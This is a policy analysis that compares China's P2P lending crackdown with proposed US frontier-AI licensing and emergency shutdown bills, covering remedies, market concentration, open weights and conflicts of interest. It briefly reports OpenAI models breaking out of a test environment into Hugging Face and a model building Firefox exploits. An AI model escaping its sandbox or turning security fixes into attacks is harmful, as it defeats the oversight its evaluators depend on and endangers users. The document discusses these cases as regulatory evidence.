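The Kill Switch Act lets a developer go to court sooner but gives it less protection inside the department. If officials don't answer a developer's petition within five days, the bill treats their silence as a refusal. Orders under the bill have no expiry date, so a developer could remain shut down because officials did nothing. Much the same happened to Chinese platforms waiting for registration. Adding the FRONTIER Act's time limits would fix the problem, because officials would have to justify each extension.

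### Steps between a warning and a shutdown

The FRONTIER Act sets out several steps to take before an emergency. When a verification organisation finds a weakness at one of the largest developers, it recommends a remedy. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. The government receives the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report, and can order another assessment to check whether the developer has made the changes.

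The July text is less clear about what happens if the developer refuses. It fines companies that fail to answer the verifier or that mislead the government, but it does not plainly require them to carry out the remedy. The under secretary's regulations would have to say when corrective action is compulsory. Without a firm rule, officials could lack the power to act against a developer that ignores a serious weakness until catastrophe is imminent. They would then be in a similar position to the Chinese authorities, who tolerated bad practices for years and then had to act drastically.

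An emergency order can at least be narrow. The Commerce Secretary could limit a model for particular users or purposes, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software, and leave the rest of the service running. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials are to consider requiring similar measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one ability or returning users to an earlier version.

Narrow orders work only if developers can carry them out. June's export controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Developers should therefore have to test partial restrictions before an emergency.

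Chinese officials had intermediate options. Under the December 2017 notice, a platform that cooperated but failed inspection could merge with another firm or wind down gradually, according to Han Kun Law Offices. To choose between these, officials had to know whether the platform's loans were sound, and often they did not know. Likewise, to disable only a model's dangerous ability, an AI regulator would need evaluators who could identify that ability and confirm that the restriction worked. Otherwise, it might have to stop the whole model.

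### What customers would lose

Customers of a suspended model would lose a service rather than savings, but the loss could still be serious. If a hospital used a model to summarise patients' records and had no replacement, its doctors would immediately have to read every record themselves. But if the hospital could return to last year's version within an hour, its staff might notice only slower or poorer summaries.

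Returning to an earlier version of a model is a good remedy when the fault is new. It is less useful if the earlier version has the same fault, or if the customer's software works only with the latest version. A FRONTIER Act order would also normally cover modified versions of the model, so a bank that had paid to adapt it could lose its own version.

The Kill Switch Act would require developers to notify users of an order where practicable, and would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The emergency section of the July FRONTIER text does not require notice to customers. Congress could add a notice requirement, with an exception for cases where a warning would help an attacker.

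Neither bill sets out how to close a developer permanently. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights after an order, but someone else would have to pay to guard them if the company ran out of money. Britain requires P2P platforms to plan for their own closure, and large AI developers could have a similar duty. Each developer would name an organisation to take over the weights, set aside money for security staff, and keep an older model ready for customers who could not manage without one.

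## Where lending platforms and AI developers differ

In mid-2014 the average Chinese P2P platform had less than $4 million of capital. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the value of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion each. Differences like this make some of the Chinese lessons more applicable to AI and others less.

### A few large developers instead of thousands of small platforms

Businesses worldwide were spending on AI at a rate of $176.8 billion a year in September 2026. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), 69 per cent of that went to the leading AI labs, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. The market for direct access to models, which customers buy for use in their own software, is even more concentrated.

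| Developer | Share of business spending on direct access, 2025 | Share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies several months earlier and put OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of spending on models, according to The Decoder. Each investor found a company it had invested in to be in the lead, but both found that a few suppliers dominate. Google's share in the table is probably too low, because it sells much of its AI as part of other products.

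China's regulators had too many lending platforms to inspect, and the small number of AI developers removes this cause of failure. Huang recommends that regulators who cannot quickly hire more staff make it harder for new lending platforms to enter the market. The cost of training a frontier model already limits entry to the AI market.

But refusing permission to one of these companies costs far more than refusing it to a lending platform. When an official in Shanghai delayed a platform's registration, savers could choose from some 2,500 others. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 10 per cent, a month's delay would cost the company about $550 million. A refusal could also decide which company leads the market. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, expects Anthropic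 and Google to lead, while Parekh sees a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. If either is right, blocking a model from one of the two leaders for long would leave the other with little competition.

Large companies are also harder to punish with fines. The highest fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, is about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue. A company that earned more than that a day from a banned model might keep offering it and pay the fine.

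Because there are few leading AI developers, the lesson about overworked inspectors applies less strongly, and the lesson about officials' fear of blame changes. A Chinese official could leave a platform waiting at little personal risk, but an American official who did this to a leading developer would soon hear from the company, its customers and members of Congress. The American regulator is therefore less likely to leave applications unanswered for years, and more likely to approve a doubtful model because the company is too important to refuse.

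### Who is harmed, and whether the harm can be undone

Most people who lost money in P2P lending had chosen to use a platform. Many misunderstood the risk, and some lost savings they could not afford to lose, but no lender could lose more than they had put in. The harm spread somewhat beyond lenders, because borrowers lost access to credit and the government had to deal with angry lenders across the country. But Chen and colleagues report that before the collapse, regulators outside China generally thought P2P lending was too small and had too few links to banks to endanger the financial system.

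AI models can harm people who have never used them. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who used Firefox could have been a victim. The militant group Boko Haram uses AI to plan attacks in Nigeria, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

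A lender who distrusts a platform can stop using it, and platforms that lose enough lenders go out of business. The victim of an AI-assisted attack has no such choice, and the attacker may be a customer with no reason to leave. Market pressure therefore protects people who aren't customers even less than it protected P2P lenders, who got little protection from it.

Regulators can learn from failures when many occur and each does limited damage. Suppose 2,000 platforms are operating, 5 per cent fail each year, and each failure leaves RMB 9 million unpaid, the average in 2017. After a year, the regulator has 100 cases to study and lenders have lost RMB 900 million. Now suppose there are five AI developers, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is just under 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵), so the regulator would wait about ten years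 on average for its first case. Until then, the rules would have had no real test, and the first case could kill thousands of people.

A regulator can still learn from near misses. No one died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but officials learned from it that a test environment could fail. Most faults in AI models are more ordinary. If a model invents a legal case, a court can reject the document and the developer can correct the model. But officials can learn little from a long record of minor faults about the chance of a rare disaster with a different cause.

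This difference strengthens the case for regulating early, at least for the most dangerous abilities. It also limits what AI regulators can copy from Britain, which began with modest rules for P2P lending and tightened them later. That approach suits reporting requirements, whose faults officials can correct, but not a rule on whether a developer may release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because officials might discover the rule's weakness only after an attack.

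### Fraud and uncertainty

The owner of a fraudulent lending platform knows about the fraud, and investigators can find evidence of it in bank records. Even an honest AI developer, though, may not know what its model can do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this problem in November 2026. OpenAI tracks how well its models predict text, using a score that falls as they improve. According to Parekh, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. New abilities, including useful coding and expert hacking, appeared along the way, and nobody knew in advance when. An unreleased model had reached about 0.73. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot name them, so inspectors would not know which abilities to test for.

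Uncertainty also played a part in P2P lending. Platforms used machine learning to predict which borrowers would repay, and Chen and colleagues warn that such systems learn from past loans and may fail when conditions change. People in the industry knew the technology was creating risks nobody fully understood. An honest platform could be badly wrong about its borrowers, but it would find out within months because P2P loans were short and missed payments are easy to count. An AI developer might not discover a dangerous ability in its model until someone used it.

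AI companies can commit fraud too, for example by leaving a bad test result out of a safety report. An auditor could catch this by comparing the report with the company's internal records, so China's lesson about checking what firms say about themselves still applies. But even a perfect audit would not establish how a model will behave. Background checks on a company's owners might have kept some swindlers out of P2P lending, but they would be less useful for AI companies because they reveal almost nothing about a model's behavior.

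Custodian banks offer a better example, because they could prevent theft even when no one knew whether a platform's owner was honest. Similarly, a developer could test a new model on computers with no internet connection and limit who can use it at first. These precautions reduce the harm even from abilities that no one has discovered yet.

### Whether AI companies could suffer a run

P2P platforms depended on lenders who could all stop lending at once, so a missed registration deadline could help bring down even a platform whose borrowers were paying on time. An AI developer's customers have no savings with the company to withdraw, but its investors could lose confidence.

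Investors cannot quickly withdraw most of the money they put into a developer. If someone buys a new share from the company for $100 and its price falls to $50, the investor loses $50 but the company keeps the $100. Anthropic raised $107 billion this way, through its stock market flotation in November 2026 and a private share sale, according to Pejic.

The fall in AI shares that autumn partly tested how developers cope when investors become nervous. Worries about AI companies' prospects caused a sharp fall in stock markets, according to 信報's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Pejic also points to higher interest rates and a growing political backlash against AI, which made it harder for AI companies to go public. Expectations about government policy may therefore have contributed to the fall, but neither article shows by how much.

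Anthropic still went ahead with its flotation and could raise money, though at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion. A P2P platform in a panic often could not raise any money.

OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because it is still private and loses much more. Its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Pejic thinks that if OpenAI went public, investors would value it well below its last private target of $1.25 trillion. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI would have to cut its spending on computing, but this would probably take months.

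Debt is closer to the funding of a P2P platform, because companies often need new loans to repay old ones. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially strong companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Bondholders cannot demand early repayment just because the news is bad, but a company can run short of cash if lenders refuse to renew its debts as they fall due. Smaller firms are already under strain. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that the data-centre company CoreWeave had a difficult October because it had borrowed heavily and interest rates were rising.

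Trouble could also reach developers through their customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Some customers depend on the same investors as the developers. The investment firm Coatue, for example, invested in Anthropic after investing in the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which buys access to Anthropic's models. If such investors stopped funding start-ups, the start-ups would buy less AI and the developers' revenue would fall. The Bank of England considers AI financing so circular and opaque that stress in one part is increasingly likely to spread to others, according to 信報.

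News of regulation could hurt an AI company's finances, but there is no evidence that it could ruin a sound one within weeks, so the Chinese lesson about deadlines and panic applies much less strongly to AI.

But the amount of money at stake strengthens the lesson about timing. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That is about 20 times the peak of outstanding P2P loans, although the two figures measure different things. Chinese officials believed they could close P2P lending if it went wrong, but an American government that waited several years to start licensing might be unable to refuse approval for a leading model without alarming bond investors.

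### Published weights and foreign developers

The Chinese government could shut a lending website, though the loans remained unpaid. It also had little reason to worry about foreign platforms, because P2P loans across borders were rare. An AI regulator can't shut down a model once its developer has published the weights, and it has to worry about foreign developers because people can download weights published in other countries.

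In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which can run on two desktop computers, according to Patience. No one can recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards, so a regulator could not rely on the developer's promises about how the model would behave.

The best open models, which developers publish, are slightly less capable than the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Researchers measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) do this for general ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) looks at hacking, and Semafor reports a British government institute's estimate of the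 hacking gap.

| Estimate | Date | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| British institute | August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |

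The true gap may be larger, because these comparisons leave out developers' unreleased models and open models may do better on familiar tests than on new ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, but that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

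Suppose that on 1 January an American regulator refuses to approve a closed model because it is too good at hacking. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model six or seven months later, the refusal has given companies until July or August to fix their software. That time is valuable, but the refusal has only delayed criminals' access to the same hacking ability.

Refusing to release the American model might not slow the foreign one much. Some people in the industry suspect Chinese developers of training their models on American models' answers, which would be harder if the American models stayed private. But Interconnects argues that such copying contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

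Moonshot also has a commercial reason to keep publishing its model's weights, and an American licence would not change that. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that giving the weights away lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's own computing capacity would allow.

American companies already use these models. 岳 reports that open models' share of American business use rose from 11 to 19 per cent in the year to September 2026, but that they received only 4 per cent of spending because they are so cheap. Chinese models took 89 per cent of the money that American businesses spent on open models. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that by 1 November, Chinese models had processed more text than American ones for 27 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access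 to many models. If licensing delayed American models or made them more expensive, more customers might switch.

Congress could require a licence for any company that runs a powerful foreign model for American customers. This would reach banks and cloud companies, but not a criminal with a downloaded copy. Requiring American developers to get permission before publishing weights would also have a limited effect as long as Chinese open models are stronger. When Amazon released its open model Ergo in December, a stronger Chinese one had been available for almost a month. Requiring permission would matter more if an American company were about to publish the first open model with a dangerous ability.

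Open models therefore strengthen the case for acting early, but even early licensing conditions would help only temporarily unless other countries, above all China, adopted similar ones.

### The government as a customer

The American government buys frontier AI for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, so it would be licensing its own suppliers. The Chinese state did not need P2P platforms for its own work, though some local governments borrowed through them and the central government wanted the platforms to lend to small firms.

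Officials could be too lenient if the government benefits from a model's approval. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes proposals for the government to take shares in AI developers. If it owned 10 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and refusing to approve a model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the government would lose $7.5 billion. Even without shares, an agency that wanted a new model for its own hackers might press the regulator to approve it.

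A government that depends on a supplier may also use its regulatory powers to win a contract dispute. The Defense Department named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June export controls. But a developer that is negotiating with one part of the government while waiting for permission from another has reason to fear that the negotiations will affect the decision.

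China's conflict of interest was mostly local, and stricter central supervision could have reduced it. In the United States the conflict is within the federal government, so there is a stronger case for a regulator independent of the departments that buy AI.

### Courts, legislatures and the press

Chinese regulators ended P2P lending through administrative notices, without a legislative vote. Companies in China can sue government bodies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a platform had little hope of overturning a national policy. American and European regulators face stronger limits. Companies can challenge a European Commission decision in EU courts, and American developers can sue regulators in federal court.

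The Center for American Progress notes that the U.S. administration has had to fight in federal courts over its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A developer in such a dispute can at least make officials defend their decision before a judge, although the judge may defer to the government when it cites national security.

Courts are less useful when a company never receives a formal decision. The developers that delayed releases at the government's request had no refusal to appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release. A court could strike down such a demand, but only if someone revealed it and sued.

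Congress and the press can help expose such demands. Several senators have written to the administration asking about its unpublished framework. Public debate can also stop a policy before it starts. In the summer of 2026, Washington considered banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In China, the news outlet Caixin reported on P2P registration delays and platform failures, but reporters there could not rely on an opposition party or an independent court to take up what they found.

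These limits make a sudden ban on a whole industry less likely than it was in China, but they do much less to prevent the other Chinese failures. A court can't supply a regulator with inspectors, and a legislature can write a bad definition even after long public debate. Scrutiny may even make officials more cautious about approving a model, because a disaster would lead to hearings and front-page stories. A right to sue over a refusal or a missed deadline would let developers press officials to decide, which P2P platforms could not do.
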